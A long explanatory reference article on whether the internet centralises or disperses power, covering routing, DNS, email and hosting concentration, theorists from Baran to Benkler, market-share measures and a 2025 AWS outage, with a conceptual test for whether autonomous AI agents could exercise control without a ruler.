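# Does the internet centralise or disperse power, and could autonomous AI systems control the world without a ruler?

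## What do centralised power and control without a ruler mean?

The internet is a worldwide collection of computer networks that exchange data under shared technical rules. It has no single point of control, and in its early years many people expected it to weaken censors, gatekeepers and monopolies. Much of what people do online now passes through services run by a few very large companies. Engineers, lawyers and political theorists still disagree about whether networked technology concentrates or disperses power.

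Artificial intelligence (AI) has added a second question, because software can now carry out long tasks with little supervision, and thousands of people and companies can run such programs on the same network. Together, many of these programs could conceivably control people without any person, company or machine directing that control. Both questions require distinguishing how a system is laid out from who can decide what it does.

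### How the internet works

To send a photograph over the internet, a computer divides it into packets, small blocks of data that each carry the destination's address. Machines called routers forward each packet one step at a time, and the receiving computer puts the packets back in order.

The routers belong to many owners. The internet joins tens of thousands of separately run networks, among them those of telephone companies, cloud providers and government departments. APNIC's *BGP in 2025* (2026), an annual survey from the registry that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, put the number at about 77,900 in January 2026, counting only networks that used the older of the internet's two addressing schemes. About 11,400 of these carried traffic for other networks, while the rest handled only their own.

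The networks find routes to one another through the Border Gateway Protocol. Each router announces the addresses it can reach to its neighbours, and each neighbour compares the new path with those it already has. If the new path is better, the neighbour stores it and announces it in turn, with itself as the next step. If a path disappears, the router uses the best remaining path it has stored. APNIC points out that each network has its own slightly different view of the internet, and that no view is authoritative.

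The Domain Name System (DNS) converts the names people prefer into the numerical addresses routers use. Servers all over the world answer the lookups, but the names all depend on a single top-level list, the root zone, because a name has to lead to the same place for everybody. Nottingham, in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, treats this central list as essential to the system. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which includes representatives of governments, network operators and users, oversees the root zone.

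Websites also need computers to run on, and many owners rent them from hosting companies such as Amazon or Cloudflare. Platforms are built on top of this infrastructure and include social networks, marketplaces and other services where people meet or trade. They often benefit from a network effect, which means they become more valuable to each user as more people use them. Early services such as email had many providers whose systems could exchange messages, but Nottingham observes that many of today's platforms have a single provider and no compatible alternative.

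### The shape of a network and the power over it

The usual terms for the shape of a network date from the Cold War. In *On Distributed Communications*, a RAND Corporation memorandum for the US Air Force, Baran (1964) asked what kind of network would still work after an enemy attack. In a *centralised* network, every station connects to one hub, like the points of a star, so destroying the hub cuts off every station. A *decentralised* network joins several stars into a larger one. It doesn't rely completely on one point, but losing a few hubs can still break it up. In a grid-like *distributed* network, each station has links to several neighbours, so messages can travel around damaged parts.

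Baran tested a distributed network on a model grid of 324 stations. He varied the chance that an attack would destroy each station, then counted the surviving stations in the largest group that could still communicate. With roughly three times the minimum number of links, the network lost few stations beyond those the weapons destroyed, even under very heavy attack, and adding more links helped little. This result depended on being able to choose new paths after the damage. When Baran instead gave every pair of stations three fixed paths, even slight unreliability considerably reduced the network's ability to communicate.

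A network's layout does not determine who owns its nodes. Phenomenal World's *Decentralize What?* (2019) gives the example of a mesh network in which one internet provider owns most or all of the nodes. An enemy would find such a network hard to destroy, but its customers would still have to deal with a single company.

Nottingham's RFC 9518 defines centralisation as a state in which one entity or "a small group" can observe, capture, control or charge rent for an internet function, to the exclusion of everyone else. The entity may be a person, a group or a corporation, and an organisation with good internal governance still counts. The function may be as basic as routing or as familiar as a social network. The ability is enough, even if it is never used, so a company that alone can block a service's messages has centralised power over that service even if it never blocks one. Such a position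 is a chokepoint, a place in a network whose holder can cut others off.

Centralisation in this sense is not always a fault. The root zone needs a single keeper, and a few specialised firms may handle card payments better than many amateurs would. Nottingham worries most where a centre is unnecessary, answers to nobody and is hard to displace. (He writes for himself here, and the engineers who set internet standards have not adopted his view as a consensus.)

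He also distinguishes his subject from two other kinds of centralisation. Technical centralisation exists where the failure of one machine or cable can bring a service down. Political centralisation exists where a country can control how a function reaches the whole internet. Together with his own definition, these give three layers at which power can gather or disperse: the machines, the firms that own and run them, and the states with authority over those firms.

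One layer can be centralised while another is dispersed. In July 2025 a fire in one Cairo building, the Ramses Central telecommunications hub, disrupted internet and telephone services in Egypt, and APNIC recorded disturbances in the routes of four separate networks that shared this weak point. A large cloud company, by contrast, spreads its work over so many machines that the loss of one hardly matters, but one management sets the software and the rules for all of them. Many competing firms can also fall under the law of one state. For similar reasons, researchers have to measure concentration separately for each function. *On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web* (2024) does this for web hosting, DNS service, the endings of web addresses and the issuing of security certificates.

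### Email at the three layers

No central machine carries all email. When someone sends a message, their mail program passes it to a mail server. That server looks in the DNS for the MX record, a public entry that identifies the server that accepts mail for the recipient's domain (the part of the address after the @ sign), then connects to that server and delivers the message. Different providers can run different stages of this path, as *They Will See Johnny's Message* (2026) describes. Any domain owner can take part by setting up a server and publishing a record.

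Most domain owners nonetheless have someone else run their mail servers. Liu, Akiwate and colleagues (2021), in *Who's Got Your Mail?*, traced the companies that handle mail for 93,538 popular domains. They had to look beyond each domain's published mail record, because an organisation can list a server under its own name that leads to Google's machines. Between 2017 and 2021, the five largest companies' combined share of these domains rose from 40.1% to 49.0%, while the share of domains that ran their own servers fell from 11.7% to 7.9%.

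More recent counts depend heavily on which domains they include. *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) covers the million most popular domains. Of those with a mail record, Google received mail for 21.8% in July 2026 and Microsoft for 16.8%. Berezin identifies providers by server name, so his figures do not continue the earlier series. *State of Email DNS 2026* (DNS Archive, 2026) covers 30.3 million domains, many of them small, and puts Google at 12.0% and Microsoft at 9.6%. *From Diversity to Dominance* (Seijsener, 2025), a student project at the University of Amsterdam, found that five hosts had up to 70.1% of the email hosting in one European country's domain. All of these studies count domains, and every personal Gmail address belongs to the same domain, so the figures don't measure how much of the world's mail Google handles.

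Email's technical rules do not require a chokepoint, but large providers have become one, partly because of spam. Nottingham notes that defences against spam have made a private mail server laborious to run. A small operator also has little recourse if a large provider rejects its mail.

Both leading providers are American, which brings in the third layer. Liu and colleagues point out that US law lets the government use a warrant to obtain data that Google holds, even if the data belong to a foreigner abroad. The US government can also use sanctions. On 9 October 2026 it sanctioned the International Criminal Court in The Hague, and National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* (2026) explains that American persons and companies may now deal with the court only under a licence or an exemption. One licence covers information technology and cloud services, including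 email and web hosting, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* (2026). American firms can therefore keep providing the court's email, but only with the US government's permission.

Outsiders may find it hard to tell what a provider has done under this sort of pressure. The court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, reported that he had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him in 2025. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* treats the loss of the account as fact and reports that Microsoft insists it never stopped serving the court. The court has since replaced Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German product. Changing suppliers may not fully protect it. Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026) warns that companies outside American jurisdiction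 also hold back for fear of losing access to American banks.

### Autonomous systems and AI agents

Software has begun to make some of the decisions that people make in firms and governments. In this reference, an *autonomous system* is software that pursues a task and chooses its own steps without a person approving each one. A mail filter that applies a fixed rule is therefore not an autonomous system. An *AI agent* is an autonomous system that runs on an AI model and can use tools, send messages and act over many steps. For example, an AI agent asked to arrange a conference might search for venues, write to hotels, compare the replies and book a room. Other authors define these terms differently, and network engineers use "autonomous system" to mean one of the separately run networks that make up the internet.

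Autonomy here means that an agent chooses its own steps. Somebody normally still sets the task, pays for the computing and can switch the program off, so the three layers apply to agents as they do to email. A million agents running on machines all over the world might all belong to one firm, or to a million people who all depend on one supplier. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) looks for this kind of dependence by applying a standard index of market concentration to the servers through which agents reach their tools.

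### A test for control without a ruler

The phrase "control without a ruler" has no settled meaning, so this reference uses a working test of its own. A lasting arrangement counts as control without a ruler if it meets three conditions:

1. It restricts people's choices.
2. People cannot contest it, or leave it, at a cost they could bear.
3. No person or group could end it by its own decision.

In the last condition, a "group" means a body that can already make a decision and carry it out, such as a cabinet, a company board, a cartel or a parliament. Without this limit, the term would include all of humanity, which could end almost any human arrangement if everybody acted together.

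A dictatorship restricts people who can neither contest it nor easily leave, but it is not control without a ruler, because the dictator could lift the restrictions. If the generals would depose a dictator who tried, then the dictator and the generals hold power together, and the country still has rulers.

An oligopoly, a market in which a few firms hold most of the trade, comes closer to centralised power without a ruler. Suppose three companies provide nearly all of a country's email and each rejects mail from small independent servers. If one company began accepting their mail, the small operators still could not reach the customers of the other two, so no company could end the exclusion alone. But the three could end it by agreement, and a parliament might compel them to. This is rule by a few, which the definition in RFC 9518 already covers with the words "a small group".

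A traffic jam has no ruler. Each driver sets out for ordinary reasons, their cars together stop traffic, and no driver could clear the jam by deciding to. But it is gone by evening. Drivers can also take the train, leave earlier, or complain to a road authority, which may be able to widen the road or charge drivers to use it. A jam would pass the test only if it lasted for years on a country's only road and no authority could do anything about it.

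The internet's routing system has a mild version of the same problem. APNIC describes it as a tragedy of the commons, because a network that splits its address announcements into many small ones to reduce its own costs adds to the load on every other network's routers. Nobody directs this burden, and no single operator could remove it. Operators need more memory and equipment as a result, but the burden doesn't control anyone's life.

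Philosophers dispute whether an arrangement that passed the test would amount to domination, which usually means subjection to a power that can interfere with one's choices and that one cannot hold to account, and the test does not settle the matter. The test is also imprecise when a body could end an arrangement only by ruining itself. A government might keep the legal right to switch off software that its hospitals and banks had come to depend on, but know that using that right would be ruinous. Whether that government could still end the arrangement "by its own decision" is a matter of degree, and depends on how much damage the shutdown would do and how quickly people could take the work back.

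## Why was the internet expected to disperse power?

In the 1990s and early 2000s, many people who built or studied the internet expected it to weaken governments, publishers and large companies. They reasoned that because the network only carries packets, anyone can publish or launch a service without the network operators' permission. Publishing would become cheap, so newspapers and broadcasters could no longer decide what the public hears. People who could reach one another cheaply could also do large jobs together without a boss. The idea of a network that only carries packets began as advice to engineers.

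### The end-to-end principle

Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, asked which jobs a network should do itself and which it should leave to the computers at either end. Their main example is a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. The network might lose a packet, but A's disk might also return bad data, a program might make a mistake while copying, or either computer might crash. A perfectly reliable network would remove only the first of these dangers, so the program would still need its own check.

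For this check, A stores the file with a checksum, a short number computed from the file's contents. After the transfer, B reads the finished copy back from its own disk, recalculates the checksum and sends it to A. If the two numbers differ, the program restarts the transfer. This catches errors wherever they arose. The general rule, now known as the end-to-end principle, is that the programs at the ends should perform any function that only they can perform completely. The network may do part of the job, but only to improve performance.

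Programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology learned this when a faulty machine damaged the source files of an operating system. The machines that connected the institute's local networks checked every packet that travelled between them, so the programmers assumed that their data was safe. But one machine swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes while it copied data internally, where no check applied. The files' owners had to compare them by hand with old listings.

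The principle has limits, because some error correction inside the network is still worthwhile, although it need not be perfect. If a network loses one message in every hundred, a file of 100 messages will arrive complete only about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100), and a file of 1,000 messages almost never will.

Saltzer and colleagues were writing about cost and correctness, and others interpreted their argument politically. A network that does not interpret the data it carries does not have to be changed when someone invents a new use for it. Two people can write a program, run it on their own computers and start exchanging data, and the network operators between them do not have to approve it or even know about it. If the program encrypts the data, the operators cannot read it.

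### Cheap publishing and voluntary cooperation

The legal scholar Yochai Benkler based an economic argument on this openness in *The Wealth of Networks* (2006). He explains that from the mid-nineteenth century, anyone who wanted to reach a large public needed expensive equipment such as mechanical presses or radio transmitters. Its owners usually had to earn their money back in a market, and they gained great influence over what everybody else read and heard. By 2006, about a billion people owned a computer with a network connection and could publish without first persuading the owner of a press or transmitter.

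Cheap equipment also changed how people could work together. People have always done useful things for reasons other than money, but anyone who wanted to produce an encyclopedia used to need a publisher. A network let many volunteers combine small contributions. Thousands of loosely connected programmers built GNU/Linux, an operating system that competed with Microsoft's, and 4.5 million people lent their computers' spare time to SETI@home, a search for signals from extraterrestrial life. Benkler calls this kind of cooperation, which depends on neither managers nor prices, peer production.

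Critics objected that if everyone can speak, nobody can be heard, unless money once again decides who gets attention. Others pointed out that a few websites already attracted most readers. Benkler replied that the fair comparison was with commercial mass media, which had served public debate badly. He also described how an unknown writer might find an audience through sites on the same subject, which link to one another, as Australian fire brigades' sites do. Readers of these sites notice a good post, larger sites pick it up, and it may eventually reach a site with hundreds of thousands of readers. This process depends on readers and site owners choosing the links, so Benkler's reply is much weaker where one company's ranking software chooses what people see.

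Benkler thought that a technology makes some actions easier and that people tend to do more of what is easy. He also thought that law and culture can counteract this tendency. He expected established companies to fight for copyright and telecommunications rules that protected them, and he was uncertain whether the internet would disperse power.

### Barlow, Kelly and Castells

John Perry Barlow, a lyricist for the Grateful Dead and co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, was much less cautious. In February 1996 the United States adopted a telecommunications law that, by his account, threatened people with a $250,000 fine for swearing online. Barlow (1996), in *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, told governments that they had no right to rule the internet's users and no means of enforcement that those users had reason to fear. Laws about property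 and identity depended on matter, he wrote, and "There is no matter here." He argued that states could not coerce online identities, because they had no bodies, and that good rules would emerge from ethics and enlightened self-interest.

But Barlow conceded that governments still ruled people's bodies, which undermines much of his argument, because a state can arrest internet users or seize servers. The US Supreme Court struck down the law's ban on indecent material in 1997, so internet users owed that victory to a constitution and judges. The title of Quartz's *The stirring, prescient, amazingly naive Declaration of Independence of Cyberspace* (2016) is a fair description of the declaration.

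Kevin Kelly, the first executive editor of *Wired* magazine, used biology as a model for the network. His book *Out of Control* (1994) compares beehives, ecosystems, markets and computer networks, in which many parts respond to their neighbours and produce an order that none of them planned. Even a hive's queen gives no orders. Kelly praised such systems because they adapt easily and survive when they lose some of their parts. He also admitted that nobody can fully predict, understand or steer them, which would be a serious fault in a system that had begun to restrict people's choices.

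The sociologist Manuel Castells saw domination in networks as well as freedom. In a passage reproduced in LABoral's *The Network Society*, he writes that "the power of flows takes precedence over the flows of power". Roughly, he means that the workings of networks shape events more than the interests of the people who act through them do. Being inside or outside a network therefore matters a great deal. A shop that cannot join the card-payment networks loses customers even if nobody wishes it harm. In *A Network Theory of Power*, Castells (2011) calls the advantage that members of the core global networks have over everyone else "networking power".

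His account still allows for opposition and for identifiable powerful people, especially those who set a network's goals or connect one network to another. In *Communication, Power and Counter-power in the Network Society*, Castells (2007) argues that direct communication between users helped social movements intervene in politics, but that media corporations and established politicians moved into the same space. The media theorist Alexander Galloway went further, treating the internet's protocols themselves as a means of control without a centre.

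### Who holds power in Wikipedia?

The prediction about volunteers largely came true. In March 2000 two employees of AOL, then a leading internet company, released a file-sharing program called Gnutella. AOL worried about copyright and tried to withdraw it a day later. But the employees had published the source code under a free-software licence that let anyone copy and change it. Other programmers did so, and AOL could not stop them.

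Wikipedia is the most familiar success. By 2006 about fifty thousand volunteers had written a free encyclopedia that was a serious rival to the *Encyclopedia Britannica*. Anyone can edit most of its articles, but editors choose administrators from among themselves, who have extra powers to delete pages, lock articles and block accounts. On the English-language edition, an elected Arbitration Committee rules on the worst disputes about editors' conduct. A non-profit organisation, the Wikimedia Foundation, runs the servers and owns the name.

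Benkler (2016), in *Degrees of Freedom, Dimensions of Power*, considers the authority of Wikipedia's community more legitimate than the foundation's. The foundation could still switch off the servers, and under Nottingham's definition that ability is enough to count as centralisation. The free licence limits this power because dissatisfied editors may copy the whole text and publish it elsewhere, though they would find it much harder to take the readers with them. Wikipedia therefore has a hierarchy, but its members can also dispute its decisions and vote on parts of it.

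### The trusted operators of the early internet

*The myth of the decentralised internet*, an article in *Internet Policy Review*, argues that the internet has always had centres. It draws on early technical standards and mailing lists, as well as interviews with more than 30 people who had built or run the early networks.

The ARPANET, a research network funded by the US Department of Defense, connected its first four sites in 1969. Its routing computers chose paths themselves by measuring the quality of their links. But one firm, Bolt, Beranek and Newman, monitored and managed all of them under a government contract. Faults could send packets round in endless loops, and several generations of equipment had to work together, so the engineers found it easier to have one authority in charge.

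The publicly funded NSFNET, which the National Science Foundation began to develop in 1985, had a tree structure. Universities connected to regional networks, which connected to one national backbone. The backbone's operators kept a central list called the Policy Routing Database. The backbone and the regional networks blocked any route announcement that did not match this list, so a new network could not exchange traffic with the rest until its details were added. Administrators usually arranged this by email with people they knew, and many of the interviewees recalled that "everybody trusted everybody."

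Engineers designed the Border Gateway Protocol in this setting, and it still connects the internet's separate networks. The first version, which appeared in 1989, prevented circular routes by having each network add its own number to an announcement before passing it on, and ignore any announcement that already contained that number. But the protocol could not check whether a network could reach the addresses it announced. This mattered little while the backbone's operators could catch false claims.

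Private companies took over in 1995, and a tangle of competing networks replaced the tree. Planners had set up a new central database of routes but could not make anyone use it, and many companies kept their routes out because the entries would have shown competitors who their customers were. If a small network now wrongly announces a bank's addresses, its neighbours may pass the announcement on, and the bank's traffic may go to the wrong place. Engineers elsewhere have to notice the fault, find the people responsible and get them to fix it. They often rely on colleagues they have met through professional groups such as the North American Network Operators' Group. The staff of a few dozen large networks matter most, because those networks carry traffic between countries and continents.

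Networks also depend on central registries. Five regional bodies, including APNIC, assign addresses and network numbers so that no two networks receive the same ones. These registries also lead the Resource Public Key Infrastructure, a scheme for checking route announcements. The holder of a block of addresses uses a certificate that traces back to a registry to sign a statement of which network may announce those addresses. Other networks can then reject any announcement that conflicts with the statement. Some operators distrusted the scheme because it gave central authorities a role in routing, though many have since adopted it.

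The article concludes that the internet is "distributed", meaning that power lies in several centres of different kinds. (Baran used the same word for a grid with no hubs.) That conclusion is a strong objection to Barlow's view that no outside authority could govern the network. It is a weaker objection to Benkler's argument, which depended only on cheap equipment and a network open to new uses. The registries and backbone engineers did not approve individual web pages or programs, and the article accepts that early users could create services without anyone's permission, though the NSFNET backbone restricted commercial traffic.

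The article also warns that designers who assume a new system has no centre will not make its actual centres accountable, and a government or company may then capture one unnoticed.

### Benkler's second look

By 2016 Benkler himself thought that the internet was helping a fairly small group of companies and governments accumulate power. He still believed that the early internet had dispersed power, but the packet protocol was only one of the reasons. More than five thousand internet providers also competed over ordinary telephone lines, personal computers ran software from anyone, and open groups of engineers set the standards. Much of that later changed, although the protocol stayed open.

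Benkler compares AOL's failure to stop Gnutella with Apple's rejection, in February 2014, of a game that mocked the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un. Apple controlled the operating system and the only ordinary way to install programs, so its refusal kept the game off the iPhone. Remote storage gave companies similar power. In 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindles, explaining that the company that had uploaded them did not have the rights. Few firms can now compete to provide home broadband, because laying fibre cable is so expensive.

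All of this is compatible with the end-to-end principle, which places complex functions in the computers at the ends of the network but doesn't specify who controls them. A phone and an Amazon server both count as ends. Early users mostly owned and ran their own computers, but many users now rely on devices and servers that a company controls.

Free software protected users less than its supporters had hoped. The Mozilla Foundation, which develops the Firefox browser, belonged to a movement that had fought for some twenty years to keep copy protection out of the web's basic standards. Netflix wanted copy protection for its films, and Microsoft, Apple and Google pressed for it. In 2014 Mozilla gave in, because Firefox would have lost users if it could not play Netflix. Anyone could still copy and change Firefox's code, but this did not help Mozilla resist, because viewers were unwilling to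 give up their films.

Benkler thought that dispersal had succeeded in some places. The share of adult American internet users who had uploaded a video more than doubled between 2009 and 2013, to about a third, although many relied on commercial platforms such as YouTube. He did not regard dispersed power as good in itself, since the early internet's openness had also helped criminals and spammers. He wanted people to have several systems under different control, so that they could use one to escape pressure from another. His proposals included wireless networks owned by their users and encryption controlled by the device's owner. He also recognised that people may not use the alternatives they have. Owners of Android phones could install programs from outside Google's store, but as far as Benkler could tell, most Android apps still came from Google's store or Amazon's.

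## How concentrated has the internet become, and why?

Most popular websites use a small fraction of the hosting companies available to them. Four computer scientists at Stanford University counted more than 12,000 companies that hosted at least one popular site, but in every country fewer than 206 of them hosted 90% of the popular sites. They published their first results in *On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web* and the final, peer-reviewed version a year later.

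The final version of *Formalizing Dependence of Web Infrastructure* (Habib, Ruth and colleagues, 2025) covers the 10,000 most visited websites in each of 150 countries, using lists that Google compiles from Chrome users who agree to share their data. For each site, the team identified the company whose machines delivered the page and the company that answered its DNS lookups. They recorded the certificate authority, which confirms to a visitor's browser that it has reached the real site, and the ending of the web address, such as .com. Most of the data date from May 2023, and the team measured hosting again in May 2025.

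The method has two limitations. It counts every site equally, so a national bank has no more weight than a recipe site near the bottom of the list. Also, the company that delivers a page may not be the one that stores it. Cloudflare, for example, keeps copies of other people's sites on servers around the world and filters out attacks. The study counts it as the host of every site it delivers, even if another company stores the original.

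### The centralisation score

Earlier studies mostly added up the shares of the five or ten largest companies, which can hide large differences. In both Azerbaijan and Hong Kong, five companies host 59% of the top sites. But in Azerbaijan the leader has 42% and the runner-up 5%, while in Hong Kong they have 33% and 12%. To tell such cases apart, the Stanford team used a score that takes in every provider:

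S = Σ (aᵢ / C)² − 1/C

Here aᵢ is the number of sites on provider i, and C is the total number of sites. The score is the sum of the providers' squared shares, minus 1/C. Suppose a country has ten sites, and four providers host 6, 2, 1 and 1 of them. The squared shares are 0.36, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.42. Subtracting 0.10 gives a score of 0.32. If five providers host two sites each, the squares add up to 0.20 and the score is 0.10.

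The formula comes from a measure called earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one heap of earth into another. Here it compares the actual web with an imaginary one in which every site has its own provider. Each site's distance is the number of other sites on its provider divided by C, which is ten in this example. The six sites on the largest provider each have a distance of 0.5, for a total of 3.0. The two on the next provider add 0.1 each, and the remaining two add nothing because each already has its own provider. The total is 3.2, or 0.32 per site. For a long list of sites, the score is almost exactly the chance that two sites picked at random have the same provider.

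Economists call this sum of squares the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, and American competition authorities use it to judge mergers. Habib and colleagues cite guidelines under which a market below 0.10 is competitive and one above 0.18 is highly concentrated. They set no threshold of their own, since a healthy number of providers may differ from one function to another.

### Results in 150 countries

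Thailand had the most centralised hosting, with a score of 0.3548. Cloudflare delivered 60% of its top sites, which accounts for almost the whole score. Iran had the least centralised hosting, at 0.0411, because its largest provider had only 14%. The United States was the median country, at 0.1358. The number of companies made little difference, since Thailand and Iran both had unusually few.

The other functions gave quite different results.

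| Function | Average score | Least centralised | Most centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | 0.1429 | Iran, 0.0411 | Thailand, 0.3548 |
| DNS service | 0.1379 | Czechia, 0.0391 | Indonesia, 0.3757 |
| Certificate authorities | 0.2007 | Taiwan, 0.1308 | Slovakia, 0.3304 |
| Endings of web addresses | 0.3262 | Kyrgyzstan, 0.1468 | United States, 0.5853 |

The figures for address endings come from an appendix that was not peer-reviewed. Slovakia has one of the world's lowest scores for hosting and the highest for certificates, so a single figure for "the internet" in Slovakia would mean little.

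Cloudflare was the largest host in every country except Japan, where Amazon led. The two companies' combined share correlated closely with the hosting score (0.90). Other global companies, such as Google and Microsoft, had much less effect because sites were spread among several of them. Local companies usually lowered a country's score, although one, SuperHosting.BG, hosted 22% of Bulgaria's top sites.

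Two years later the overall pattern had hardly changed. Cloudflare's share had grown by 3.8 percentage points in the average country, and Brazil's score had risen from 0.1446 to 0.2354, largely because Cloudflare's share there grew from 36% to 46%. Russia's score fell from 0.0554 to 0.0499 as its most visited sites shifted towards Russian hosts.

### A low score can coexist with political control

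Although Iran is at the bottom of the hosting table, its government blocks many foreign services, and in November 2019 it cut most of the country off from the global internet for about a week. The hosting score counts two companies as separate even if both must obey the same ministry. Local companies host nearly 65% of Iran's top sites, which puts much of the country's web under the Iranian state's jurisdiction.

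A country can also depend on foreign companies without getting a higher concentration score. Turkmenistan has the second most dispersed hosting of the 150 countries, but Russian companies host a third of its top sites and its own companies host only 4%. Habib and colleagues call this geopolitical dependence regionalisation and measure it separately, partly by the share of a country's sites that domestic companies host. That share is 92% in the United States and averages 3% in Africa.

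American companies host the largest share of top sites in all but five of the 150 countries. A country whose sites were spread evenly among twelve American companies would score only about 0.08 for concentration, even though all twelve would be subject to American law. Many sites with American hosts reach visitors from servers in the visitors' own region, which makes pages load faster, but an American court can still give orders to the company that runs the servers.

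### Market shares in cloud computing and search

Counting websites misses the programs that companies run out of public view, such as payroll or stock control. Spending on cloud services, which rent out computing power and storage, covers more of them. The research firm Synergy estimated that Amazon received 26% of this spending worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, and Oracle and Alibaba 4% each (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*).

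Together the three leaders had 61%. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put their combined share at 61% in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 63% in 2025, so it has barely changed. Amazon has lost share to Google. The sum of the squares of the three shares fell from 0.141 in 2025 to about 0.129, so by this measure the market has become slightly less concentrated.

Although the three companies' share of the market has plateaued, their quarterly revenue rose from roughly $41 billion in 2023 to $102 billion in 2026, as total spending grew from $68 billion to $168 billion. AI services now make up about a third of the market, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). AI has also brought in new competitors. SpaceX, which bought the AI company xAI, has 3% of the market, and Anthropic has 2%.

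Search is much more concentrated. StatCounter, a firm that counts the visits search engines send to a sample of websites, put Google's worldwide share at around 90% during 2025. In August 2024 the American judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. He found that it had handled 89.2% of general searches in the United States in 2020, and 94.9% of those on mobile devices. Neither count includes the questions that people now put to chatbots. A 90% share would by itself give the search market a score of about 0.8, more than twice Thailand's score for hosting.

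### Why do large providers grow?

One cause is the network effect, in which a service becomes more useful as more people join it. Ten people on a messaging service can form 45 pairs, and twenty can form 190. If two services can't exchange messages, a newcomer will usually join the one that more of her friends use. That gives the next newcomer a stronger reason to do the same, so a small early lead can become a very large one. The same happens in marketplaces, because buyers and sellers each go where there are more of the other.

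Network effects concentrate users on one service only when competing services are incompatible. A Gmail user can write to somebody on any other mail server, so email's network effect benefits all providers alike. Network effects also explain little about Cloudflare's position, because a visitor to a bakery's website gains nothing if a florist's site uses the same host.

Economies of scale better explain the concentration of hosting. A delivery network needs machines in many cities and a lot of software before it can serve its first customer well. Suppose this costs $100 million a year, and each customer adds another $1. A company with a million customers must charge each of them $101 a year to break even, while one with ten million must charge $11. The larger company can undercut the smaller one or spend the difference on a better service, and either choice brings it more customers.

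A large company can also sell several functions together. Cloudflare, for example, usually delivers a site's pages only if the site also uses its DNS service, and it obtains customers' certificates from a few authorities. A site owner who picks a host may therefore also be picking a DNS provider and a certificate authority. Habib and colleagues suggest that some of the web's centralisation reflects providers' choices, with site owners merely accepting the defaults.

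In search, data adds another advantage. When many people type the same words and click on the third result, the search engine can move that result up. Better results attract more users, whose clicks improve the results again. More data soon stops helping with common searches, such as those for the weather, because smaller engines also receive plenty of them. It matters more for rare searches, which a smaller engine may never have received. Mehta found that Google received nine times as many searches each day as all its rivals combined, and in September 2025 he ordered it to share some of its data with competitors.

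Switching costs keep customers where they are. To move to Google, a shop that has built its website around one of Amazon's own databases must rewrite the parts of the site that use the database, transfer the data without losing orders, and perhaps pay for both systems until it trusts the new one. If this costs $50,000, a rival has to offer savings worth more than that, and the current provider can raise its price by nearly as much before the shop has a reason to leave.

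Changing a search engine, by contrast, takes a few seconds and costs nothing. Yet Google paid other companies $26.3 billion in 2021, mainly to be the default search engine on their browsers and phones. It presumably would not have spent so much if most people picked a search engine for themselves. The payments also strengthen the other advantages, because they bring in searches, which bring in data and advertising money.

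Defending a site against attackers is also expensive. In a denial-of-service attack, thousands of hijacked machines send a site more requests than it can answer, so real visitors cannot get through. The defender needs enough capacity to receive all the requests and pick out the real ones, and a small company cannot afford to keep that capacity idle between rare attacks. A provider with millions of customers can, because attackers seldom hit all of them at once. It also learns from an attack on one customer how to recognise the next. Owners whose sites have been attacked have a strong reason to move behind a large provider, much as spam drove many organisations to give up their own mail servers.

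It is still unclear how much each cause contributes. Habib and colleagues stress that their measurements do not establish causes, even for simple patterns. For example, Czech companies host about a quarter of the most popular sites in Slovakia. This may be because Slovak site owners choose Czech hosts or because Slovaks like to visit Czech sites.

### Preferential attachment

Some physicists have tried to explain the web's inequality without any of these economic details. Barabási and Albert (1999), in *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*, modelled a network that grows one node at a time. Each newcomer links to existing nodes, and the chance that it picks node i is

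P(i) = kᵢ / Σⱼ kⱼ

where kᵢ is the number of links that node i already has and the bottom line adds up the links of all nodes. If three websites have 6, 3 and 1 links, a newcomer will choose them with chances of 60%, 30% and 10%. This rule is called preferential attachment. It is a reasonable guess about how people link, because a page that many others link to is easier to find.

In the model, the proportion of nodes with k links eventually falls off as 1/k³, so nodes with 200 links are about an eighth as common as nodes with 100. Networks whose links follow a power law like this are called scale-free. They have a few giant hubs and many nodes with hardly any links. No one plans the hubs, and the biggest are mostly the nodes that arrived first.

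Preferential attachment by itself does not produce a monopoly. An early node stays ahead of later ones, but its share of all links shrinks as the network grows. For one node to get nearly all the links, its attraction has to grow faster than its number of links. A strong network effect might cause this, if people avoid the second-largest messaging service because hardly anyone they know is on it.

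Real networks also fit the model less well than many people once believed. Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested nearly a thousand networks from biology, technology, transport and social life. Only about 4% showed the strongest kind of evidence for a power law. For most networks, a log-normal distribution, another lopsided curve, fitted at least as well as a power law. Such networks can still be very unequal, but the result counts against any claim that growing networks must concentrate links in the way the model predicts. Prices, defaults and competition law may therefore have more influence than the model suggests.

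### The cloud outages of 2025 and 2026

Market shares give only a rough idea of who depends on a company. An outage gives more direct evidence, because people find out which of their services stop.

On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault began in the northern Virginia data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains that programs find DynamoDB, one of the company's databases, through DNS records that list the addresses of its machines. One program regularly wrote a new plan for these records, and three copies of a second program, working independently for safety, put the plans into effect.

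That night one copy ran unusually slowly. While it was working through an old plan, another copy applied the newest plan and began to delete those that were long out of date. The slow copy had checked that its plan was current only at the start, so it overwrote the new record with its old one. A moment later the other copy's clean-up deleted that old plan, which left the database with no addresses. The software could not repair this, so engineers had to do it by hand.

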